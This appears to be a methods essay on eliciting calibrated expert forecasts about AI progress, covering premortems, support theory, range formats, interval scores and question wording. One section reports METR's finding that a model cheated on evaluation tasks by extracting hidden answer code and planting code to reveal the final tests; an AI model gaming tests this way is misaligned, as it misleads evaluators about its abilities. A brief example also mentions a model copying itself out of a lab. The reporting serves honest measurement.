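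All of this concerns past events, but a similar effect appears when people look ahead. In *Integrating Temporal Biases*, students thought of either 3 or 12 ways they could succeed or fail on a real exam before taking it. Thinking of 3 ways to fail had the same effect as thinking of 12 ways to succeed.

A survey should therefore ask for one to three counter-reasons. One was enough to improve calibration in the 1980 study, and three worked as intended before the exam. Two did not backfire in the experiments on the war, though they didn't significantly reduce the bias either (54% against 58%). None of these studies tried numbers between four and ten, so nobody knows at what number the request starts to backfire. Asking for eight may not backfire with an expert who can easily think of that many.

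It also matters whether people have to list a set number of reasons. In the first experiment of 1980, students wrote down all the reasons they could find and could stop when they ran out. They averaged about three per question across all four categories, and their calibration improved. An expert who is asked for ten reasons against her estimate and finds only five may take this as a sign that the estimate is sound. Survey designers can prevent this by telling experts that objections may be hard to find because nobody knows a new system well yet, which is often true in AI.

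### Imagining that the forecast has already failed

In a premortem, people imagine that a plan has failed and write down what went wrong. The psychologist Gary Klein developed it for project teams, where members may keep doubts to themselves if the leader is enthusiastic. For an AI forecast, the prompt might read: "It is January 2029, and no model has reached an 80% time horizon of eight hours. What happened?"

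The idea draws on an experiment by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), who found that people give more reasons for an event when told that it definitely happened. Whether the event was in the past or the future made little difference, so the useful part of a premortem is probably treating the outcome as certain rather than imagining that it is 2029. The experiment didn't check which reasons turned out to matter, so the additional reasons weren't necessarily better ones.

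In Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010), students assessed a plan for dealing with a flu epidemic at a university. Their confidence in the plan fell more after a premortem than after a general critique, a list of pros and cons, or a list of cons alone. This study, too, measured confidence rather than calibration.

A premortem assumes failure, so it probably avoids the problem that Sanna and colleagues found, at least while reasons come easily. But it also makes one outcome vivid, and Hirt and Markman started from the idea that explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely. An even-handed version would add a second scenario: "It is January 2027, and a model has already got there. What happened?" I know of no test that scored forecasts made after either version.

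### When a detailed path makes an outcome seem likelier

In 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked some professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the next year. They asked others for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then break off relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first, since it is one way for the first to happen, but the average estimate was 0.47% for the second and 0.14% for the first.

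Support theory, which Tversky and Koehler proposed in 1994, offers a general account. People judge descriptions of events rather than the events themselves. Each description has a certain support, *s*, which is the strength of the evidence it brings to mind, and the judged probability of A rather than B is

*s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

People can judge an event to be more likely when its description spells out its parts, because the description reminds them of possibilities they had overlooked or makes those possibilities more vivid. When people judge the parts separately, their estimates tend to add up to an even higher probability. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, people put the chance that a death was due to natural causes at 58%. Other people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their answers added up to 73%.

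The same thing can happen to a risk estimate. Take the chance that a cyberattack carried out with AI will cut off power to a million people by the end of 2030. Suppose an expert who considers this as a whole says 10%, and an equally informed colleague estimates four routes separately:

| Route | Probability |
|---|---|
| Stolen passwords | 5% |
| An unknown flaw in control software | 4% |
| A compromised supplier | 4% |
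| Any other route | 3% |
| **Sum** | **16%** |

Some of the difference could be double counting, since two routes might both succeed. But if the routes are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95 × 0.96 × 0.96 × 0.97, or about 15%, so overlap explains only one of the six points. Adding up the routes in a report would make the risk look half again as high, even though both experts know the same things.

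Naming things that could prevent an event has the opposite effect and lowers its judged probability. Suppose an attack has a support of 1 and its absence a support of 9, which gives a probability of 10%. If naming routes to the attack raises its support to 1.5, the probability rises to 1.5/10.5, or 14%. If naming things that could prevent the attack, such as quick repairs, backup systems and arrests, instead raises the support for its absence to 13.5, the probability falls to 1/14.5, or 7%. Naming both gives 1.5/15, which is 10% again.

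The lower total may still be wrong, because the first expert may have forgotten about suppliers. When Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) left whole branches out of diagrams showing why a car won't start, people hardly noticed that anything was missing. Splitting can correct this kind of omission. The safest order is to ask for the total first, then the routes, and then to show the expert both figures and let her decide which to change. A survey that compares two risks should split both into a similar number of parts or split neither.

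These results are also a reason not to introduce a question with a long scenario. Each added step can only lower the probability of the whole scenario, but it may make the scenario feel more likely. For example, a scenario might have a model copy itself out of a laboratory, earn money and buy computing power. If those steps have chances of 20%, 50% and 50%, each assuming the ones before, the whole scenario has a 5% chance.

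### Briefing experts on what lies outside their field

Organisers can give experts topics to think about instead of asking them to come up with reasons themselves. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis, Fischhoff and Morgan, 2021) describes a pilot study on energy technology. Some forecasters received briefings on policy, economic and social factors that could affect a technology's future, and they gave wider ranges than forecasters who received no help. The pilot compared only the widths of the ranges and didn't test how often they contained the true values.

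Briefing experts suits some AI questions better than others. A researcher asked about AI companies' revenue may know a lot about models but little about how fast businesses sign contracts, and revenue had the lowest hit rate in the survey for 2025. A policy briefing would probably add less to a forecast for a mathematics benchmark. Like a counter-reasons prompt, a briefing can also push a best guess in the wrong direction. A briefing about regulation and power shortages gives experts reasons to expect slower progress, and one about investment gives them reasons to expect faster progress.

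### What accurate forecasters write

In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) looked at what good forecasters write without a special prompt. They used software to analyse the explanations that people gave in forecasting tournaments run for the American intelligence community. Among other things, they measured whether an explanation used a comparison class, a set of similar past cases. When asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one forecaster used a comparison class by noting that the last such launch had been in 2017, while another used none and wrote about Kim Jong Un's need for attention.

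The software also distinguished two kinds of complexity. *Dialectical* complexity means weighing views that conflict ("however"), and *elaborative* complexity means piling up reasons on one side ("moreover"). The correlations with accuracy were:

| Feature of the explanations | 485 forecasters, 2019 | 1,948 yearly records, 2011–2015 |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |
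| Number of words | 0.12 | smaller than the two above |
| Tentative words such as "maybe" | 0.17 | 0.03 |

Dialectical complexity predicted accuracy better than elaborative complexity did, which fits the 1980 results. Forecasters who sounded unsure were not reliably more accurate. A correlation of 0.20 accounts for only 4% of the differences in accuracy between forecasters. It also doesn't show that writing "however" makes anyone more accurate, since good forecasters may know more about both sides.

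The tournaments also included random assignment, which gives better evidence about causes. Training in probability that covered comparison classes made forecasters use them more and raised accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. Judging trained forecasters on how well their explanations followed the guidelines added about 21 words per explanation but only another 0.04 standard deviations of accuracy. An organiser who makes experts fill in a box headed "reasons against" and checks only that they have done so should expect a similar result, with longer answers and little gain in accuracy. Forecasters' own reports are also a poor check, because whether they said they had used a comparison class correlated with accuracy at only 0.15, half as strongly as the software's assessment of what they had written.

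A forecaster interviewed in RAND's *Forecasting Best Practices* first sets a baseline from the data, then asks why it might be wrong and looks for anything that could shift it. For an AI capability, this would mean extending the trend in past scores, then looking for one or two reasons why the next score could fall well above or below it. This order makes sense because an objection to a trend is easier to judge than an objection to a hunch. However, Karvetski and colleagues did not test the order, and only 15 of the 399 questions in their 2019 tournament were about technology.

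## Asking for ranges instead of single numbers

Once an expert has thought of one reason a benchmark score could beat her best guess and one reason it could fall short, she can estimate how far above or below her guess it might land. Her answers form a range, which, unlike a single number, shows how certain she is. The range will probably be too narrow, as 90% ranges were in the studies Moore and Healy reviewed, but how much too narrow depends heavily on how the question is asked.

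### Why ranges come out too narrow

Juslin, Winman and Hansson proposed in 2007 that people recall a few similar cases and take the spread of those cases for the spread of everything that could happen. Suppose an engineer has to forecast how much the best score on a new benchmark will rise in a year. She remembers how much four earlier benchmarks rose, and uses the smallest and largest rise as the ends of her range. If the new benchmark behaves like the other four, its rise is equally likely to rank anywhere from first to fifth among the five. It will therefore fall outside her range two times in five. With *n* remembered cases, the chance that the range contains the truth is

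(*n* − 1) / (*n* + 1),

so she would need 19 cases to reach 90%. She can remember all four cases correctly and still be overprecise, because small samples rarely include the extremes.

Another explanation is that people start from a best guess and don't move far enough away from it. If so, stating the best guess first should make ranges narrower. Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy*, tested this in three experiments with 550 members of the public, who answered questions such as what percentage of an adult's bones are in the head. Some gave their best guess before the ends of the range and others gave it after. The order made no detectable difference to the width of the ranges, people's confidence in them or the hit rate. It significantly affected the accuracy of best guesses in only one of nine comparisons. The experiments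 don't rule out the explanation, because people may silently form a best guess before they name a lowest value. But they do suggest that reordering the questions won't fix the problem.

People may also narrow their ranges to be helpful. Yaniv and Foster argued in the 1990s that people give up accuracy to be more informative. An expert who says a score will land "between 5% and 95%" will almost certainly be right, but she may feel that she hasn't answered the question.

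### Producing a range or judging one

An organiser can set a confidence level and ask for a range: "Between which two scores are you 80% sure the result will fall?" Or she can give the range and ask how likely it is: "How likely is a result between 30% and 60%?" Someone with a settled view of the probabilities would answer both consistently, but most people don't. Teigen and Jørgensen (2005) asked people for ranges that would contain a quantity, such as the population of Spain, with 90% confidence. According to *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates*, the same people later judged that their ranges would contain the true value far less often, for example 50% of the time. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004), in *Subjective Probability Intervals*, found that overconfidence almost disappeared when people judged the probability of a given range instead of producing their own.

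The memory explanation accounts for this difference. An engineer who remembers four cases can count how many fall between 30% and 60%. Her count may be too high or too low, but it isn't biased in either direction, whereas the distance between her smallest and largest cases tends to understate the real spread.

Someone has to choose the fixed ends, and experts may take them as a hint. Winman and colleagues also developed an adaptive method, which Haran, Moore and Morewedge (2010) describe in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment*. The expert sees a range and says how likely it is to contain the truth. The next range is narrower if her answer is above the target confidence and wider if it is below, until the two match. The method helped, but when people went back to producing ranges themselves, the ranges were too narrow again. An AI survey without special software could collect ranges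 from half the panel and ask the other half to judge them.

If an organiser does fix the confidence level, her choice matters. Mandel and colleagues cite a finding by Budescu and Du (2007) that 90% ranges were too narrow, 70% ranges were about right and 50% ranges were too wide. People would produce this pattern if they adjusted the width too little when the requested confidence changed. On a bell curve, a 90% range should be 2.4 times as wide as a 50% range.

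### Asking for each end separately

Soll and Klayman (2004) compared two ways of asking for an 80% range. Some people gave both ends in answer to one question. Others answered two questions, one asking for a number they were 90% sure was too low and the other for a number they were 90% sure was too high. The single question produced ranges that contained the truth 39% of the time, compared with 57% for the two questions, which closed almost half of the gap to 80%. Soll and Klayman suggest that each question brings different evidence to mind. For example, an expert asked only for a low score may think of a benchmark on which progress stalled, while one asked only for a high score may think of a new training method.

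Haran and colleagues found no such gain when 103 people forecast the temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead. Ranges from one question and ranges from two both contained the actual temperature 74% of the time. The two-question ranges were 10 degrees Fahrenheit wider on average, though a few extremely wide ranges pulled up that average. Each person answered in every format, so their first answer may have shaped the later ones, which would hide a difference between formats.

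Separate questions also fix the meaning of each end of the range, an advantage that doesn't depend on these results. The expert has said that there is a 10% chance the value is below the range and a 10% chance it is above.

### The three-step and four-step formats

In the three-step format, an expert gives a lowest value, a highest value and a best guess, and the organiser decides in advance what confidence the range should carry, such as 80%. The four-step format leaves that to the expert. For a benchmark score, the questions might be:

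1. Realistically, what is the lowest the score could be?
2. Realistically, what is the highest it could be?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the score will fall between your lowest and highest values?

The four-step format combines the two approaches above by having the expert produce a range and then judge it. She doesn't have to work out the endpoints of an 80% range, which few people have practised doing.

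*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs‐Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) tested these formats on people forecasting quantities in their own fields. In two studies, with 21 and 24 participants, epidemiologists and public health experts forecast rates of infectious disease. In the third, 34 ecologists and biologists forecast populations of marine invertebrates. Across all three, 80% ranges contained the truth 68.1% of the time, a shortfall of 11.9 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3).

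Speirs-Bridge and colleagues call this a substantial improvement on earlier studies, but those studies used different people and questions. The direct comparison between the formats is better evidence. In the second and third studies, the four-step format reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations more than the three-step format did, with an interval from 0.04 to 1.18. The fourth question probably helps, but the benefit could be anything from negligible to very large.

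The format doesn't eliminate overprecision. When Mandel and colleagues converted the ranges in their experiments to 80% confidence, the ranges contained the truth 65%, 67% and 62% of the time. All the participants stated their own confidence, so we can't tell from these figures whether doing so helped. The ranges were about 40 points wide on a scale of 0 to 100, but about a third of them still missed the truth because the best guesses were off by about 20 points on average.

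In the first two of these experiments, about a quarter of the answers were incomplete or inconsistent, for example with a best guess outside the range. The share fell to 11% in the third, which added reminders about the correct order. An online form can catch such mistakes before the expert submits the answers.

### Converting ranges to the same confidence

One expert may be 60% sure of her range and another 90% sure, so their ranges aren't directly comparable. Hemming and colleagues convert them to a common confidence level, usually 80%:

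new lower end = best guess − (best guess − lower end) × (target confidence / stated confidence)

new upper end = best guess + (upper end − best guess) × (target confidence / stated confidence)

For example, an expert might give a best guess of 40% for a score, with a range of 30% to 60% and a stated confidence of 60%. Widening the range to 80% confidence means multiplying the distance from the best guess to each end by 80/60, or 1.33. The new lower end is 40 − 10 × 1.33 = 26.7%, and the new upper end is 40 + 20 × 1.33 = 66.7%.

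The formula assumes that a range's width grows in proportion to its confidence, as if the probability on each side of the best guess were spread evenly and then stopped. Taken literally, the formula implies that this expert is certain the score will fall between 23.3% and 73.3%, which she never claimed. If the probability instead follows a bell curve on each side, her 80% range is 24.8% to 70.5%, which is close to the formula's answer. The gap is larger for a 90% range, which is 25% to 70% under the formula and 20.5% to 79.1% under the bell curve. Converting a 95% range to 80% narrows it by 16% under the formula and by 35% under the bell curve. The formula is therefore safest when the stated confidence is already near the target.

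It can also produce impossible values, as in the second and third of these invented cases:

| Quantity | Lowest | Best guess | Highest | Stated confidence | 80% range from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score on a new benchmark | 30% | 40% | 60% | 60% | 26.7% to 66.7% |
| Score on an easier benchmark | 80% | 92% | 98% | 50% | 72.8% to 101.6% |
| Time horizon | 3 hours | 10 hours | 40 hours | 50% | −1.2 to 58 hours |

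Hemming and colleagues cut such ranges off at the limit, here 100% and zero. This removes the impossible values, but it leaves unclear how much confidence the shortened range deserves. For time horizons, which tend to grow by doubling, it is better to apply the formula to their logarithms. The range then becomes 1.5 to 92 hours, with an upper end more than 50% higher than when the formula is applied to the hours themselves. For scores near 0% or 100%, the formula can be applied to the logarithm of the odds, which gives 68.0% to 99.2% in the second case.

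In Hemming and colleagues' experience, fitting a curve instead of using the formula made little difference to the graphs they showed experts or to the discussions that followed. Their questions were about the Great Barrier Reef, though, and the choice matters more for AI quantities that can grow tenfold in a year or two. They also showed experts the converted ranges and encouraged them to change any that misrepresented their beliefs. An AI survey should do this too, because otherwise a hit rate computed from converted ranges partly reflects the formula.

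Conversion can't supply information that the four questions don't ask for. Hemming and colleagues point out that the format doesn't specify whether a best guess is the most likely value, the median or the average. It also doesn't show how the remaining probability is split between values above and below the range. The expert who is 60% sure the score will fall between 30% and 60% might see a 30% chance of a higher score and a 10% chance of a lower one. For someone planning cyber defences, the chance of a higher score may be the most important number in the survey, and a fifth question would reveal it.

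### Spreading probability over bins

Haran and colleagues divide the whole scale into bins and ask people for the probability that the truth lies in each, with the probabilities adding up to 100%. This makes people consider extreme values that they might otherwise overlook. An expert forecasting a benchmark score might answer as follows:

| Score | Probability |
|---|---|
| 0–20% | 2% |
| 20–40% | 13% |
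| 40–60% | 40% |
| 60–80% | 30% |
| 80–100% | 15% |

To derive an 80% range, the organiser starts with the most likely bin and keeps adding the more likely neighbouring bin until the next one would push the total probability above 80%. The bins for scores from 40% to 80% contain 70% of the probability. The range needs another 10%, which is two thirds of the 15% in the top bin, so it extends two thirds of the way into that bin and runs from 40% to 93%. The organiser can use the same answers to derive a range at any other confidence level and to see that the expert gives a 15% chance of a score above 80%.

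In three experiments, 90% ranges derived from bins contained the truth more often than ordinary 90% ranges did:

| What people estimated | People | Ordinary ranges | Ranges from bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature in Pittsburgh in a month | 103 | 74% | 88% |
| Temperature in Washington in a month | 116 | 29% | 74% |
| Years in which US presidents were first elected | 334 | 54% | 77% |

The 29% in the Washington result comes from only 24 people who answered one question each, so the result is less impressive than it looks. In both weather experiments, the actual temperature also fell near the middle of the bins, so people may have guessed the answer from the layout. The third experiment is more convincing because each person estimated 16 election years, which were scattered across the century, and everyone knew the answers lay between 1900 and 1999. Bins raised the hit rate by 23 points,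 though it was still 13 points short of 90%.

The improvement in that experiment came with ranges twice as wide, averaging 36 years compared with 18. In all three experiments, the midpoints of the ranges were no closer to the truth than before. Bins had some lasting effect, since people who had used them for the first eight presidents gave ordinary ranges about a third wider for the rest (21 years compared with 16).

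The organiser's choice of bins affects the answers. In the Washington experiment, people who saw twenty bins gave some probability to 6.4 of them on average, and people who saw ten gave some to 4.2. The twenty bins were smaller, so the ranges were narrower even though they covered more bins. For an open-ended quantity, such as AI companies' revenue, the top bin also suggests what the organiser thinks is possible. If the highest bin in the survey for 2025 had been "more than $20 billion", it would have included the actual figure of $30.4 billion, but the answers wouldn't have shown whether anyone expected revenue that high.

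### Ranges that cannot all be right

An organiser usually has to wait for outcomes to find out whether ranges are too narrow, but sometimes comparing the ranges is enough. In *You should forecast the future of AI* (November 2024), the machine learning researcher Nicholas Carlini put about 30 questions to his readers, half asking for probabilities and half for 90% ranges. One of the ranges was for the share of participants in a well-known programming contest that the best AI system would outperform. Carlini (2025), in *AI forecasting retrospective*, reports that no single value lies in more than half of the respondents' ranges, so at most half of the respondents can be right, whatever the outcome.

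Suppose five experts estimate a score and give 90% ranges of 50–70, 60–80, 75–90, 85–95 and 92–99. No score lies in more than two of these ranges, so at least three of them must miss the true score. An organiser can run this check as soon as a survey closes.

Such a result on one question could be bad luck, but Carlini found overconfidence on every question. Some of the disagreement may come from the wording. The programming question didn't name a contest, and people with different contests in mind can give incompatible ranges without being overconfident. The respondents were also readers of one researcher's website, not a sample of AI experts.

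Carlini's result looks much worse than the survey for 2025, in which 80% ranges contained the outcome 77% of the time. But he asked for 90% ranges, which Budescu and Du's finding suggests are harder to get right, and he asked about 2027 and 2030 instead of one year ahead. In February 2025 he thought it was too early to grade the answers, and he doesn't appear to have published any scores since. He planned to remind respondents of their forecasts every January from 2026 to 2030.

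### What wider ranges cost

Because very wide ranges can earn a perfect hit rate, an online game about AI facts, *AI Calibration Training*, gives more points for narrower ranges that contain the answer. Statisticians combine hits and width in the interval score, which Winkler introduced in 1972 and which, like the Brier score, rewards honest answers:

interval score = width + 2 / (1 − confidence) × distance by which the range missed

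Lower is better. For an 80% range, each point by which the range misses costs as much as 10 points of extra width. These are the scores of four ranges for the Cybench result of 82%:

| Range | Width | Missed by | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% to 69% | 14 | 13 | 144 |
| 0% to 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 34% to 90% | 56 | 0 | 56 |
| 72% to 92% | 20 | 0 | 20 |

The engineer who predicted 55–69% would have scored better if she had claimed no knowledge at all. Widening her range to 34–90% would have improved her score a great deal, but moving the range up would have improved it far more.

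A wider range can still contain the true value if its center is slightly off, as it was for SWE-bench Verified in the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, but not if the center is as far off as it was for revenue. In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv found that information technology professionals gave ranges that were better centered than students' but also narrower, so they contained the true values no more often.

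The format in *More-Or-Less Elicitation* may improve both the width and the location of ranges. People make a series of comparative choices in a computerised tool instead of estimating values directly, and the tool builds a range from the values those choices don't rule out. In four experiments, including a forecasting task, this greatly reduced overconfidence compared with eight direct estimation methods, and it also produced more accurate best guesses. But an expert who underestimates the pace of AI progress will probably do so in each comparison too.

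## Defining what counts as being able to do a task

Carlini's readers may have given incompatible ranges partly because they had different programming contests in mind. Questions about what AI can do usually leave much more unspecified than which contest is meant. Suppose two experts both believe that an agent breaks into a certain kind of web server on 10% of its attempts. One takes "Can it break in?" to mean on the first attempt and says 10%. The other imagines an attacker who lets the agent try 20 times and needs only one success, so she says 88% (1 − 0.9²⁰, if the attempts are independent). They agree about the agent, but the average of their answers, 49%, describes neither situation. Asking them for counter-reasons or wider ranges can't fix this, because neither expert has made a mistake.

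### What the question has to fix

At least eight conditions can change the answer to a capability question. For the web server, experts might fill them in as follows:

| Condition | One expert assumes | Another assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Practice servers with known flaws | Any company's real server |
| Number of attempts | One | As many as fit into a day |
| Success rate | It works at least once | It works nine times out of ten |
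| Tools and surrounding software | A model with a command line | A system built for hacking |
| Budget | $10 per server | $10,000 per server |
| Human help | None | A specialist steps in when the agent is stuck |
| Cheating | Reading the answer from the scoring program counts | It doesn't count |
| Ability or actual use | Some agent could do it in a test | Criminals are doing it |

A question has to specify both how many attempts the agent gets at each task and how many of them must succeed. An agent that "succeeds half the time" at breaking into servers might have a 50% chance on each attempt at any server, or it might always break into half of the servers and never into the rest. With five attempts per server, the first agent would get into about 97% of them, while the second would still get into 50%.

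### One model, two scores on the same day

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that the player has to work out without instructions. In September 2026 its organisers published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the games were the same but each score used a different harness, the software that shows the model each game and passes its moves back.

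With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize ran both at several levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
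| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness mattered more than the reasoning effort. Astra did far better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000, so a forecaster who knew only the budget limit couldn't have known which score to expect.

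OpenAI had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the official harness discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with this setup and 38.3% when OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history. OpenAI benefits from higher scores, but ARC Prize later found a large gap in the same direction in its own runs with Astra.

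Which harness's score to use depends on the question. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under identical, minimal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to see how well a model does with the features its developer built for it. Someone who wants to know which company has the better model needs the Standard score, but the Provider Adapter score is probably more useful for judging what a customer could do with Astra. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a third set-up, where it could write and run its own code, and warns that this result isn't comparable with its human tests because the people had no such tools.

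Results from different harnesses are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. That makes Astra's score about 13 times as high as Sol's, but with the Standard harness Astra scored 62.7%, about eight times as high. An expert who had forecast a best score of 60% could have been almost exactly right or 40 points too low, depending on the harness, which the question might not have specified.

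### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's 50% time horizon. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) warns that this is not how long the model runs. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave Sol more than 100 tasks and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same harness.

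METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment, or using strategies that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. In another, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed what the final tests would check. The estimate depends on how METR scores such attempts:

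| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them robust. METR concluded from other benchmarks and the long-term trend that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models.

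All three ways of scoring the attempts in which Sol cheated have flaws. Counting them as failures measures what Sol did within the rules, but a model that cheated on a task might have been able to solve it honestly, so the result mixes ability with willingness to follow instructions. Discarding them left METR without data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. Counting them as successes gives Sol credit for software it never wrote. An expert on cyber risk might still care about those attempts, because attackers need to be able to find hidden files and exploit bugs.

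METR adds that the prompts and exact wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. A forecasting question about time horizons should therefore specify the scoring rule and, ideally, how the question resolves if METR publishes several estimates without endorsing any. A question that specified "METR's standard method" would have resolved to 11.3 hours here, but a forecaster whose range missed that number shouldn't conclude much about her calibration.

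### Years, probabilities, tasks and occupations

Wording matters just as much when nobody can measure the answer yet. AI Impacts has run two wording experiments in its surveys of AI researchers. The first compared asking for the year by which an event reaches a given probability ("fixed-probabilities" framing) with asking for the probability that it happens by a given year ("fixed-years" framing). In 2023, the two framings produced forecasts of 17 and 34 years. Part of that gap may come from the analysis, because researchers who give probabilities for set years may never name a 50% date, so analysts have to estimate it from a curve fitted to their answers.

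The two forms also differ in how much a few extreme answers matter. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 248 AI researchers predicted which year other AI researchers would name. The median prediction was about 2050, but the average was 2074, because answers can be centuries away and a few of these raise the average. Other researchers predicted a probability instead, which can't exceed 100%, and their median was 50% and their average 44%. Anyone reporting on such a survey should specify whether they are using the median or the average.

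The second experiment asked some researchers about all tasks and others about all occupations. For the first group, the milestone was unaided machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the second, it was machines that could be built to do the same for any occupation. As *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* notes, the second group tended to give much later dates:

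| Survey | 50% date, all tasks | 50% date, all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2059 | 2164 | 105 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The figures for the newest edition of the AI Impacts survey come from a Hungarian news report, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses and used 1,580 answers, and it thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented. Between 2016 and the end of 2024, the date for all tasks moved 19 years earlier, from 2061 to 2042. The gap between the dates for "tasks" and "occupations" has nearly halved since 2022, but in the newest edition it is still about three times as large as that shift.

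Taken literally, the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks, because machines that can do every task can do the tasks that make up any occupation. The researchers who ran the 2023 survey were surprised by the gap and couldn't explain it, but they suggested several possible causes. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The question about occupations came after questions about particular jobs, which may have reminded people of work that is hard to automate. The word "occupations" may also have made some people think of physical work when "tasks" would not have. Others may have estimated when employers would replace people, although the question asked when machines could do the work. Changing one feature of the questions at a time would show which features matter.

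Definitions also get lost when others report the results. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports the 69-year gap, but describes the earlier milestone as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. This is much easier than doing every task better and more cheaply. The researchers' 2047 forecast was for the harder milestone, but a reader who relied on this description would think it was for the easier one.

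### Asking computer scientists to rate AI on school tests

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) had the same problem when asking what AI can already do. Its AI and the Future of Skills project asked computer scientists whether AI could answer questions from tests written for people. Baret, Révai and colleagues describe how the project changed its method over several rounds.

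In a 2016 pilot study, experts spent two days discussing the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills, which tests literacy and numeracy. They judged whether current AI could answer each test question, choosing Yes, No or Maybe. They agreed that "current AI" meant a system that a team could build from existing techniques with one year and $1 million.

The OECD repeated the exercise with the same instructions in 2021, and the experts disagreed about the numeracy questions. Their written reasons and discussion showed that they largely agreed about what AI could do but had interpreted the rating task differently. Some rated whether a system could answer these particular questions, while others treated the questions as samples of a broad ability. A system trained on the test's question types might pass under the first reading and fail under the second. Some experts also found the $1 million budget unrealistic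 for commercial development.

The project team then made several changes:

- Experts received a document explaining what the test measures, what makes its questions difficult and how graders score the answers, along with sample questions.
- The instructions for the OECD's school test, PISA, asked experts to outline one system that could answer all the questions, instead of imagining a separate one for each.
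- For occupational tasks, the team replaced the budget with any amount of development work, as long as it used established techniques.
- Experts could state on a scale how confident they were that their system could do the task, or choose "Don't know", and explain their rating.

The experts understood the task better after these changes, but still needed a discussion to clear up misunderstandings. Agreement had improved since 2016 on the literacy questions but not on the numeracy questions, and the ratings did not reach an overall consensus in any of the studies. One reason may be that language specialists, for example, did not know the latest results in computer vision. Longer instructions might have helped, but experts will read only a limited amount before a long questionnaire.

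The new scale may have introduced new ambiguities. An expert who puts her confidence at 50% might believe that the system would answer half of such questions, or she might have no idea whether it could answer any. Asking separately about the system's success rate and the expert's confidence in that rate would distinguish these two cases. Each expert also rated a system of her own design, so two experts could give different ratings simply because they had imagined different systems.

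The OECD eventually shifted towards benchmarks and other direct tests of AI. Experts had already been citing such results to justify their ratings, and they were hard to recruit. For one survey, the team approached 170 experienced researchers and only 18 completed it, although some were offered €800. Expert ratings are still useful where nobody has tested AI directly, but where a test exists, asking experts which results are relevant may be more useful than asking them to guess the score.

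### LEAP's three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its LEAP panel what AI would be able to do in 2030, whether or not anyone used it. A capability counted only if it cost no more than paying a suitable professional for the same time, and if the AI was typically at least as reliable as people in that job. Panelists read descriptions of "slow", "moderate" and "rapid" progress and predicted what share of the panel would choose each as the best match at the end of 2030.

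In a November 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Yarrow Bouchard criticised the survey's choice of scenarios. Even in the slow scenario, AI can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. Bouchard considers this close to human-level AI, and worries that calling it "slow" makes experts treat it as the least progress that could happen. No scenario describes stagnation, and panelists couldn't choose "none of these".

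One of the survey report's authors, not speaking for the institute, replied that the question asked for the best match, so someone who expected much less progress than the "slow" scenario described could still choose it. The question was meant to be short and to cover the middle of the range, while other LEAP questions covered more extreme outcomes. The author also mentioned that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already arrived, which is the opposite of Bouchard's view.

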